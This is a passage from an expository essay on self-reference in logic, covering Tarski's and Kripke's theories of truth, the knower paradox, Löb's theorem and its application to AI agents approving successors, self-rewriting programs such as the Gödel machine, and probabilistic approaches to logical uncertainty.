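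An agent can sometimes prove more by adding a truth predicate for its original language. Suppose we add to PA a truth predicate for arithmetic, with axioms such as "a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), the resulting theory proves no new sentences of arithmetic as long as the induction axioms apply only to formulas without the new predicate. If they also apply to formulas that contain it, the theory proves that everything PA proves is true, and therefore that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

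The hierarchy works less well for agents that comment on each other's statements. In Kripke's example, John Dean, a former White House lawyer, asserts that everything President Nixon says about the Watergate scandal is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. For Dean's claim to cover Nixon's, it must belong to a higher language than Nixon's does, and the reverse must hold for Nixon's to cover Dean's. Yet the facts can easily settle both claims. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon has said about it is also false, Dean's claim is true.

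Even when only one of them talks about the other, the speaker has to choose a level without knowing which is high enough. Nixon, for example, may have said that Dean lied about what someone else called true. Kripke concluded that a statement's level should depend on what other people have in fact said, and that the speaker should not have to fix it in advance.

### Kripke's fixed points

Kripke's alternative has a single truth predicate, True, for the whole language, and allows some sentences to have no truth value. True starts out undefined for every sentence and is extended in stages. At each stage, we evaluate every sentence using True as defined so far. At the next stage, True holds of the sentences that came out true and fails of those that came out false.

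This needs rules for sentences whose parts may lack a truth value, and Kripke mostly uses Stephen Kleene's. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise has no value. The negation of A has a value only if A does. "Some x has property F" is true if some instance is true, false if every instance is false, and otherwise has no value.

Take three sentences: A is "2 + 2 = 4", B is "A is true", and L is "L is not true".

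| Stage | Of the three, True holds of | A | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | true | no value | no value |
| 1 | A | true | true | no value |
| 2 | A and B | true | true | no value |

A does not mention truth, so it gets its value at once. B applies True to A, so it gets a value only after True is defined for A. L applies True to itself, so it could get a value only after True is defined for L. But True is defined for L only after L has a value, so L gets no value at any stage.

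Later stages never change a sentence's value, because the rules can only fill in missing values. Some sentences get a value only after infinitely many stages. If A is true, one such sentence is the claim that A, "A is true", "'A is true' is true" and so on are all true. It gets its value at a stage after all the finite ones, which combines the values from all earlier stages. The language has a fixed set of sentences, so eventually a stage adds no new values. Kripke calls this a fixed point. There True holds of exactly the true sentences and fails of exactly the false ones, so the language contains its own truth predicate. This does not contradict Tarski's theorem, because the theorem assumes that every sentence is either true or false, and at the fixed point some sentences still have no value.

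Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a value in this process. The claims by Dean and Nixon can both be grounded. Suppose Dean once said, correctly, that there was a break-in, and everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false and didn't mention truth. Then Nixon's claim becomes false at stage 1, and Dean's becomes true at stage 2. The sentence W, "W is true", is not grounded, but we could start the process with W counted as true or as false, and reach a different fixed point in each case. L is paradoxical, which Kripke defines as having no value at any fixed point.

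Because L has no value, "L or not L" has none either, although classical logic counts every sentence of that form as true. Someone who studies the construction from outside can see that L is not true, since no stage makes it true. The agent cannot truthfully say so in its own language, because there the sentence "L is not true" is L itself, which has no value. The agent needs a richer language to describe the status of L, and Kripke accepted that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

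*On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) specifies circumstances in which a language can also have a predicate for its own ungrounded sentences. Such a language must restrict self-reference, because otherwise it would contain a sentence E that amounts to "E is ungrounded or E is not true". If E were ungrounded, its first half would be true, so E would be true and therefore grounded. If E were true, both halves would be false, so E would be false, and if E were false, its second half would be true, so E would be true.

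Another way to fill the gaps is to stipulate that True does not apply to any sentence without a value. L then becomes true, because it states that True does not apply to L, which is now the case. An agent that spoke this revised language correctly would assert L and also that L is not true. True would still describe truth in the language before the revision, but not in the language the agent now speaks.

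No agent could carry out Kripke's construction as a procedure, because stage 0 requires the truth value of every sentence of arithmetic, which no program can compute.

### Adopting axioms for truth

An agent can adopt axioms about truth even if it cannot compute which sentences are true. The obvious axioms are Tarski's equivalences, True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, with the paradoxical cases left out. This works as a rule of thumb, but it is hard to say which cases to leave out. An agent could keep as many equivalences as possible without a contradiction, but the philosopher Vann McGee showed in 1992 that there are infinitely many incompatible ways to do this, and that some of them imply false claims about numbers.

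The reason is a variation on the liar paradox. Let F be any sentence of arithmetic that PA leaves open. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C that is provably equivalent to "True(⌜C⌝) ↔ F". By elementary logic, the equivalence for C, True(⌜C⌝) ↔ C, is true exactly when F is. An agent that accepts the equivalence for C as a harmless fact about the word "true" thereby accepts F, which may be false.

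Each of the best-known axiom systems for truth keeps only one of two plausible principles. The first is that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. The second is that "A is true" is true exactly when A is. Together they are inconsistent with even a weak theory of sentences. The Friedman–Sheard theory keeps the first principle and lets one infer "A is true" from a proof of A, and vice versa. A result McGee proved in 1985 implies that this theory is ω-inconsistent, which means that there is a property it proves each particular number has, though it also proves that some number lacks it. The property involves truth, and the theory's theorems about arithmetic alone are all correct. The Kripke–Feferman theory keeps the second principle and describes truth as in Kripke's construction. It proves that the liar sentence and its negation are either both true or both not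 true. Adding the rule that "A is true" follows from a proof of A would make the theory inconsistent, so an agent that reasons in it cannot always assert that its own theorems are true. Approaches based on probability give up some exactness instead.

### Knowledge and belief as predicates

The difficulties extend to an agent that has a predicate for what it knows. In 1960 the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague studied the surprise examination, a puzzle in which pupils seem able to prove that their teacher cannot give the surprise test she has announced. Grim recounts in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* that they reduced it to a purer form, the paradox of the Knower.

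The knower paradox arises from the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If the sentence is false, then somebody knows it. Whatever anyone knows is true, so the sentence would be both true and false. It must therefore be true. But anyone who has followed this argument now knows the sentence, so it is false.

Montague turned this into a theorem in 1963. Let K(x) mean that the agent can know the sentence with code x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives four principles:

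- A1: K(⌜A⌝) → A. Whatever the agent can know is true.
- A2: K(⌜K(⌜A⌝) → A⌝). The agent can know each instance of A1.
- A3: K(⌜A⌝) for every theorem A of arithmetic.
- A4: K(⌜A → B⌝) → (K(⌜A⌝) → K(⌜B⌝)). The agent can know what follows from what it can know.

Any theory that includes PA and all four principles is inconsistent. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to find a sentence N that is provably equivalent to ¬K(⌜N⌝).

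1. By A1, K(⌜N⌝) implies N, and N implies ¬K(⌜N⌝). So K(⌜N⌝) implies its own negation and must be false. This proves ¬K(⌜N⌝), and therefore N.
2. The proof in step 1 used only A1 for the sentence N, the equivalence from the diagonal lemma, and logic. By A2 and A3, the agent can know all of these, so by A4 it can know N. This proves K(⌜N⌝), which contradicts step 1.

Tarski's theorem assumes that "A is true" and A imply each other. Montague assumes only that "the agent can know A" implies A, along with some modest claims about what the agent can know. Provability in PA avoids the contradiction because PA does not prove, for every A, that "A is provable in PA" implies A.

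Idealised belief has a similar problem, even though beliefs can be false. The philosopher Richmond Thomason proved this in 1980, as described in the abstract of *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001). Suppose an agent believes the theorems of arithmetic and everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose also that it believes "if I believe A, then A" for every A, and that whenever it believes something, it believes that it does. By the reasoning of step 1, it believes the sentence that is equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". It then believes both that it believes the sentence and that it does not. Its beliefs are therefore inconsistent, and we did not need to assume that any of them were true to show this.

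#### Operators instead of predicates

A common response is to treat knowledge as an operator rather than a predicate. A predicate applies to the name or code of a sentence, while an operator such as ¬ attaches directly to the sentence. The diagonal lemma works with predicates, so it does not produce the sentence N for an operator. But an agent with only an operator cannot state generalisations such as "Anna knows something that Ben doesn't", which refer to sentences without stating them.

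Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* argues that switching to operators is not enough by itself to escape the paradox. Kripke's remark about necessity, which he extends to attitudes such as belief, is one way to see why. If the language has both an operator and a truth predicate, "the agent knows that x is true" is again a predicate that applies to codes of sentences. The problem then moves to the truth predicate, which must have gaps or levels.

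#### Restricting the principles

The computer scientists Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed a different remedy in the 1980s. They kept knowledge as a predicate but applied principles such as A1 and A2 only to sentences that one could also write with an operator. In these sentences, the predicate always applies to a sentence spelled out in full, as in "Anna knows that Ben knows that 2 + 2 = 4." The restriction excludes N because N refers to a sentence by describing how to construct it.

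They showed that the restricted principles are consistent, so Montague's principles are inconsistent because they apply to every sentence, not because they use a predicate. An agent with the restricted principles can reason about knowledge as well as one with an operator, and it can also state that Anna knows something Ben doesn't. However, the principles don't establish whether its knowledge of such general claims is reliable. Montague's theorem still applies to an agent that wants A1 for every sentence of its language.

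One can also deny that having a proof is enough for knowledge. *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences* (Halbach and Horsten 2021) uses self-reference to construct justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. This can happen with N. If A1 holds, N is true and the agent can prove it, so the agent has an excellent justification for believing it. But N is true only if the agent does not know it. On this view the agent can prove some sentences without knowing them, so A2, A3 and A4 cannot all hold.

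### Will an agent move to a stronger language?

In *Truth and AI* (2012), Abram Demski, later a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, applied Tarski's theorem to the design of AI systems. Demski started from a requirement called expressive completeness, which says that a generally intelligent system with enough training and computing power should be able to learn any concept that people can learn. A system must be able to represent a concept to learn it, so if its representation language cannot express some concept, its designers should extend the language. But by Tarski's theorem, every sufficiently powerful language cannot express at least one concept, its own meaning, and the extended language will leave out another.

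The argument shows that no fixed language is enough, but not that some concept is out of reach for every language, since truth in one language can be expressed in the next. An agent could therefore fill each gap by moving to a stronger language when it needs one. Demski had relied on this point two years earlier in a mailing-list message retracting the worry. Stronger languages allow faster reasoning and shorter statements of some concepts, so most systems would see the benefit and move up Tarski's hierarchy. Even a system whose original logic did not justify the move might start using the stronger reasoning in practice, modify itself from outside, or build a successor.

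Logic gives some support to the claim about speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on axiomatic truth describes a way of adding a truth predicate to PA that yields no new theorems of arithmetic but makes some proofs enormously shorter. The difference in length grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the new proof. An agent could notice this without having the concept of truth, because claims about proof lengths are claims about numbers, which its old language can express.

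In 2012, Demski doubted that agents would always see such benefits. Demski's example was a learner based on a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the world is in one of a fixed, finite number of hidden states and moves between them with certain probabilities. Such a learner cannot learn to match arbitrarily deep nested brackets, because it would have to track how many are open, and a finite number of states can only count up to a limit.

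If the learner also has a memory stack, a pile of symbols that it can add to or remove from only at the top, it can easily match brackets by adding a symbol for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. But the learner plans with its model, so it stores a symbol only if the model predicts a later benefit. The benefit comes when it retrieves the symbol, perhaps after a long series of other brackets, and its model cannot represent a connection across a series of unlimited length. Demski concluded that the learner would probably not learn to use the stack, and that reasonable systems may reject seemingly obvious improvements "due to lack of imagination".

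Demski did not prove this, but there is another reason to expect it. To predict which symbol will come off the stack, the model must keep a record of that symbol in its hidden states. If it has room for the record, it gains no information from the stack, and if it doesn't, it cannot predict the stack's benefit. The obstacle would be smaller for a learner that sometimes tries actions at random and repeats those that earn a reward, since it could discover that the stack helps without predicting it.

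Tarski's theorem plays no part in the learner's failure, because a hidden Markov model is much too weak to express claims about its own sentences. Its relevant limitation is finite memory. The example is still evidence against the claim that agents will adopt any stronger language that would help them. An agent can miss the benefit if it judges the change using only the model that the change is meant to improve.

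## Can an agent prove that its own reasoning is sound?

A reflection principle is a statement that what a system proves is correct. The simplest kind is "if T proves A, then A", for a theory T and a particular sentence A. If T is sound, every statement of this kind is true, but Löb's theorem shows that T can prove one only if it proves A itself. An agent that relies only on what it can prove therefore has trouble trusting even an exact copy of itself.

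### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has no proof. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin considered a sentence H that is provably equivalent to the claim that it does have a proof, and asked whether H is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is, by proving a more general theorem. Let T be a theory that contains Q, has axioms a program can list, and has a provability formula that meets the derivability conditions P1–P3. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Since H is provably equivalent to □H, T proves □H → H and therefore proves H.

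The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim. Suppose the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" is true. Then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

Löb's proof, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out in full, replaces "true" with "provable in T". Assume that T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → A). T then proves each of the following:

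1. S → (□S → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → A), by P2.
4. □S → (□□S → □A), by P2 again.
5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □S → A, from line 6 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
8. S, because line 7 is equivalent to S.
9. □S, from line 8 by P1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves A also proves "if B, then A" for any sentence B. So PA proves "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but it does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds", because it does not prove Goodstein's theorem. The second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1, since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T).

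### An agent that builds its successor

In a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI systems that design other AI systems. Their basic agent has a goal G and performs an action b only if its theory T proves b → G. Otherwise, it does something it already knows to be harmless.

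The agent could build a successor that uses the same theory and rule. It can prove that this successor will perform b only if T proves b → G. To conclude that the successor's actions will achieve G, the agent must infer b → G from "T proves b → G", which requires a reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions where it already proves b → G. The agent would therefore have to check every action its successor might take, which removes most of the reason for building a successor that is better at finding proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

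The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose a control system has to keep a water tank from overflowing. Let T₀ be PA plus the relevant facts about the tank. T₁ adds to T₀ the principle "if T₀ proves A, then A" for every sentence A, and T₂ adds the same principle for T₁.

- The first generation uses T₂. It can prove that a successor with T₁ will move a valve only if T₁ proves that this prevents an overflow. T₂ includes the principle that whatever T₁ proves is so, and the first generation therefore approves the successor.
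- The second generation uses T₁, and approves a third generation with T₀ for the same reason.
- The third generation uses T₀ and cannot approve another system with T₀. It can only approve one with a still weaker theory, for example one that restricts induction to simple formulas.

To pass on T₂ itself, the first generation would need T₂ to prove "if T₂ proves that opening every inlet valve prevents an overflow, then opening every inlet valve prevents an overflow". By Löb's theorem, T₂ would then prove that opening every inlet valve prevents an overflow.

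The loss of strength can matter in practice. Suppose a program will open one inlet valve if it finds a contradiction in T₀. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, so the second generation can prove that the valve will stay shut, but the third generation cannot. Starting with T₁₀₀ instead of T₂ would allow more generations, but each would still be weaker than the one before.

### Trusting what one cannot predict

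An agent would not need a reflection principle if it could work out everything its successor will do. But as MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and called reasoning about smarter successors Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, and so had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Similarly, an agent has to prove that its successor's actions will achieve G, without knowing what those actions will be.

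Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they studied proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. They did so because the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

#### The procrastination paradox

Herreshoff proposed an endless sequence of theories, T₁, T₂, T₃, and so on, in which each endorses the next. Tₙ's endorsement applies only if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each theory can prove its own condition by a finite check, and if set theory is consistent, so are all these theories.

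But the agents may never get anything done. Suppose their goal is for one of them to press a button eventually. Agent 1 can press it or leave it to agent 2. Agent 1 can prove that agent 2 will act only if it has proved that the goal will be achieved. Because agent 1 trusts agent 2's theory, it can then prove that leaving the button to agent 2 achieves the goal. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3. If they all wait, nobody ever presses the button, although each of them has proved that somebody will. Their theories are consistent but not sound. The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a dilemma in which the strongest ways of restoring trust lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless postponement.

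#### Safe for κ steps

Another proposal from the 2013 draft, parametric polymorphism, avoids both outcomes. It adds to PA a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified natural number. For each statement about κ, the resulting theory T also has the axiom that if T proves the statement and κ is greater than 0, then the statement holds of κ − 1. These axioms are true whichever number κ stands for, by induction. They hold trivially when κ is 0, so everything T proves is true when κ is 0. That makes the axioms true when κ is 1, and so on.

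An agent can use this theory by acting only if T proves that its action avoids disaster for the next κ steps. At the next step, its successor will have a proof of the same kind. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies that the successor's action avoids disaster for κ − 1 steps, and the present step brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve a successor with exactly the same theory and rule.

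A reply in *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out that an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, so the chain does not have to end with some agent discovering that κ is too small. But the agent also cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, because that would amount to proving that T is consistent. As far as the agent can prove, then, its actions may be safe for no steps at all. An outside observer who accepts that the axioms are true for every κ can conclude that the agent is safe indefinitely. The agent's inability to prove that κ is greater than 0 also prevents procrastination, because it would need that proof to justify leaving the button to its successor.

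*Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems, notes that a modified version of Herreshoff's sequence also avoids both difficulties. One remaining concern is naturalistic self-trust. An agent that finds a proof of A accepts A, but if it learns only that an identical machine has found a proof, Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding A until it has seen and checked the proof.

#### Agents that weigh expected benefits

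Later work drops the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. A property of an agent "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it.

The simplest theorem assumes that an agent chooses its whole policy, a complete plan for every situation, in one step, and that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues point out that the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so the result does not involve one agent trusting another.

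Their more realistic agent makes each decision separately, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, forgetting its first choice before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red, and it could do better by modifying itself. The theorem for this agent has to assume that such cases don't arise. It also assumes that each self-modification affects only a single later decision, and that the agent values its own future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

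### Believing in soundness without a proof

Critics of this research have argued that the obstacle is not real, because any agent that acts on its proofs already takes its logic to be sound, and people do this every day without proving that soundness. Soundness is about how sentences relate to the world, which the logic itself cannot express. An agent can therefore believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound, and extend that belief to anyone else who uses the same logic. If a subordinate with more computing power proves something in logic L, the agent has as much reason to accept the result as if it had found the proof itself.

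Defenders of the research ask how this belief would affect what the agent does. If the agent cannot use the belief in its reasoning, it still cannot prove that its successor's actions are good, as its rule requires. If it can use the belief, it is reasoning in a stronger system, L′, which is L plus the claim that L is sound. It can then trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, such as itself. If it instead adopted the self-referential belief "L together with this very belief is sound", its system would be inconsistent.

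Critics reply that the subordinate's other beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. This is true of a subordinate that only proves theorems. But a successor that has to build its own successors needs the same trust in L that the first agent had, so it needs L′, and the same obstacle arises one generation later. A designer could instead write trust into the rule for action, so that an agent may approve any successor that follows the same rule. But that rule would not prevent each agent from leaving the work to the next.

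### Logics of knowledge and belief

Economists and computer scientists usually describe rational agents with logics that treat knowledge or belief as an operator. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) examined what happens when these logics include self-referential sentences such as "If I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2". The proof of Löb's theorem then works for knowledge or belief in place of provability, given three more assumptions: the agent knows or believes every theorem of the logic, it draws the consequences of what it knows or believes, and it has positive introspection (if it knows or believes A, it knows or believes that it does).

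| Logic | Describes | Principles that conflict once Löb's theorem holds |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | whatever the agent knows is true; positive introspection, which follows from the other axioms |
| S4, Hintikka's choice | knowledge | whatever the agent knows is true; positive introspection |
| KD45 | belief | the agent never believes a contradiction; positive introspection |
| Kraus and Lehmann's logic (1988) | knowledge and belief together | those of S5 for knowledge and those of KD45 for belief |

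The contradiction for belief starts from the KD45 axiom that the agent does not believe 0 = 1, so "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem. The agent believes this theorem because it believes all theorems. By Löb's theorem, it then believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom.

One could reply that these logics are consistent as they stand, because the diagonal lemma does not apply to operators. Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about self-referential sentences and that game theorists already use one kind, "it is common knowledge that A", which means roughly "A is true and everybody knows this very sentence". This example supports the answer less than it seems to, because common knowledge refers to itself only positively, and S5 remains consistent when one adds it. The problematic sentences refer to knowledge of, or belief in, themselves under a negation or in an if-clause.

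Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection. The first of two proposed logics requires that an agent who believes A does not believe that it fails to know A. The second requires only that the agent does not know that it fails to know A. Both logics block the proof of Löb's theorem, but they still assume that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. These two principles are enough to bring back the knower paradox.

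For belief alone, dropping positive introspection is enough to avoid contradiction. This can be shown with a model that has an endless series of days, where the agent believes a sentence today exactly when that sentence is true tomorrow. The agent then believes every theorem, believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and never believes a contradiction. A sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence" is true every other day.

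### Adding consistency again and again

An agent that recognises its axioms as sound can strengthen them by adding the statement that they are consistent. The new axioms are also sound, so it can repeat the step. Starting from ZFC, the standard set theory, this gives ZFC⁺, then ZFC⁺⁺ and so on. A program can list the axioms of all these theories combined, so the agent can add the consistency of the combined theory too. The steps continue through the infinite ordinals, which number positions in sequences that go on after infinitely many terms, up to the first ordinal that no program can describe. Gödel concluded in a 1951 lecture that nobody can consistently claim to see that a definite set of axioms is correct and also claim that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, which does not follow from the axioms.

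Turing studied such progressions in 1939, starting from arithmetic, and found that one step beyond the finite ones is enough to prove any true sentence of the form "program p never halts". The method depends on how one describes the theory U that combines the finite steps T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Turing's description is a program that runs p for n steps before listing the axioms of Tₙ. If p has halted, the program adds the axiom that U is consistent. U would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if p halts, U is inconsistent. Adding Con(U) to U therefore yields a proof that p never halts.

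If p never halts, U has exactly the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and adding Con(U) is safe. If p halts, Con(U) is false. So the agent can know that adding Con(U) is safe only if it already knows that p never halts, and the proof gives it no new evidence.

In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger reflection principle in place of consistency and showed that the theories along some path through the ordinals prove every true sentence of arithmetic. No program can find the right steps in general, because a program that listed enough steps to prove every true sentence of the form "p never halts", and none that prove a false sentence, could be used to decide the halting problem.

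A progression also does not let an agent start an endless line of successors, since each successor must be at a lower step than the agent that approves it. An agent at the first infinite step can approve a successor at any finite step, say the millionth, but at most a million more successors can follow that one. The line ends however high the first agent starts, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

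### Theories that prove their own consistency

Some theories do prove their own consistency. From the 1990s onwards, Dan Willard constructed examples that include the axiom "there is no proof of a contradiction from these axioms, including this one". They remain consistent because they are too weak to prove that any two numbers have a product, and they treat subtraction and division as basic instead. The usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem needs large products, because the codes of proofs grow quickly as the proofs get longer. Willard's theories can still prove every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. But an agent that adopted one would lose ordinary reasoning about multiplication, and the theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence that it is consistent, because the proof just cites the axiom that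 says so.

Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that PA can prove its own consistency if one states consistency differently. The usual statement, Con(PA), is a single sentence about all proofs. Artemov uses a series of claims, one for each proof, that the proof does not end in 0 = 1. Each proof contains only formulas up to some level of complexity, and PA can define truth for that level. PA can therefore prove that every line of the proof is true, and so that the last line is not 0 = 1. Artemov gives a method that produces such an argument for any proof, and PA can prove that the method always works.

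This approach does not allow the step from "PA can show this for each proof" to "no proof ends in 0 = 1", which is still unprovable in PA. An agent that wants to approve a successor needs that step, because it has to make one decision about all the proofs its successor might find.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has "found a proof that the rewrite is useful" (Schmidhuber, quoted in Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*). Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that measures how well it is doing. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs. The proof has to show that making the change now is better than continuing to search.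 The machine can even rewrite the proof searcher, its axioms or its utility function, but it may replace axioms only with theorems that follow from the original ones.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Suppose part of its code looks for contradictions in its axioms and would prevent a large loss if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, deleting this code would save time without doing any harm, but the machine cannot prove that the code will never be needed. The Löbian obstacle also applies, because to show that a rewritten machine's later changes will be useful, the original has to infer this from the fact that the new machine will have proved it.

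Hegelich and colleagues propose dropping the requirement of proof. In their design, a new framework must preserve the old one's reasoning and settle at least one question the old one left open. They accept that the new framework may turn out to be wrong, and the two conditions are weak enough to allow this. For example, PA together with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent meets both conditions, because it keeps every proof in PA and settles a question that PA leaves open.

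*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system that still requires proof, but of something more modest. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and it can change its own rules while running. A person or a language model proposes a change along with a proof that programs that already worked will still give the same results. The proof checker Lean checks the proof, and the system rejects the change if the proof fails. For example, the system accepted a new rule under which applying a number to other numbers multiplies them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a rule that would have doubled every numerical result.

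Requiring a proof of safety for every change doesn't avoid the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a change affects how the system judges later changes. Amin handles this with a tower of levels, in which the rules for accepting changes at one level can change only if the level above approves. Throughout, the system relies on Lean's small proof-checking core without requiring it to prove its own soundness. A change can meet the standard without being useful, so the person or language model that proposes changes still has to find good ones.

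## Does replacing proof with probability remove the limits?

An agent that can neither prove nor refute a sentence can still give it a probability. This relaxes some of the limits without removing them. An agent can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, though not exactly. No program can compute probabilities that respect every logical relation between sentences of arithmetic. Logical induction, a computable method from 2016, avoids this problem by respecting those relations only in the long run.

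### Coherent probabilities

Suppose an agent gives every sentence A of arithmetic a probability P(A) between 0 and 1. Its probabilities are coherent if they meet two conditions:

- If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that P(¬A) = 1 − P(A), and that P(A) is at most P(B) whenever PA proves A → B.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains coherence by using a coherent probability assignment P to build a theory at random. The construction starts from PA and goes through all the sentences in order. If PA and the earlier choices neither prove nor refute a sentence A, it adds either A or ¬A, and the chance of adding A is its probability given those choices. The result is a complete and consistent theory that contains A with probability P(A). A coherent probability assignment therefore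 amounts to a probability distribution over the complete, consistent theories that extend PA.

Coherence is a strong requirement, because a coherent agent can be uncertain only about sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a calculation proves it, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

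### Probabilities that collapse into truth

Putnam wanted a formal theory of inductive reasoning to have a language rich enough for science and to assign probabilities that a learning machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that these two requirements conflict. How badly they conflict depends on whether the probabilities must also satisfy the Gaifman condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964. This condition requires the probability of "some number has property F" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)".

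The condition is natural if "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. But in arithmetic it forces every probability to be 0 or 1:

1. PA proves or refutes every sentence without quantifiers, so the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones 0.
2. Take the sentence "p halts", for some program p. If p halts, PA proves it, so the probability is 1. If p never halts, PA refutes, for each particular number, the claim that it codes a finished computation of p. Every finite "or" of these claims then has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition "p halts" does too.
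3. Negation swaps 0 and 1, so "p never halts" also has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
4. If every instance of F has probability 1 or 0 according to whether it is true, the Gaifman condition gives "some number has F" the right value as well. Repeating this covers sentences with any number of quantifiers.

The agent is therefore certain of exactly the true sentences. If a formula of arithmetic defined its probabilities, the formula for "P(A) = 1" would define truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. (The printed version of the theorem multiplies the probabilities of incompatible sentences, but its proof adds them, so the product appears to be a misprint.)

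Mercier and colleagues also show that one can adopt the Gaifman condition without noticing, because it follows from assigning probability only to models that contain nothing but the standard numbers. Gaifman and Marc Snir did this in 1982, knowing that arithmetic could not define the resulting probabilities. They proposed requiring a definition only for the probabilities of simple observation sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", since those determine all the other probabilities. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language, because such sentences use no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers.

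#### Without the Gaifman condition

An agent that drops the Gaifman condition can be certain that 0 has a property, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, and still doubt that all numbers have it. For example, for each number n, the agent is certain that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it may give Con(PA) a probability of only 0.9.

Such probabilities can be limit computable. One example gives probability 1 to everything that the trial-and-error agent with a verdict on every sentence ends up believing, and 0 to everything else. It is useless for learning, because new evidence cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. Averaging the probabilities of several such agents that start from different assumptions makes learning possible. If one of two equally weighted agents assumes that the first swan is white and the other assumes that it is not, then seeing the swan changes the average.

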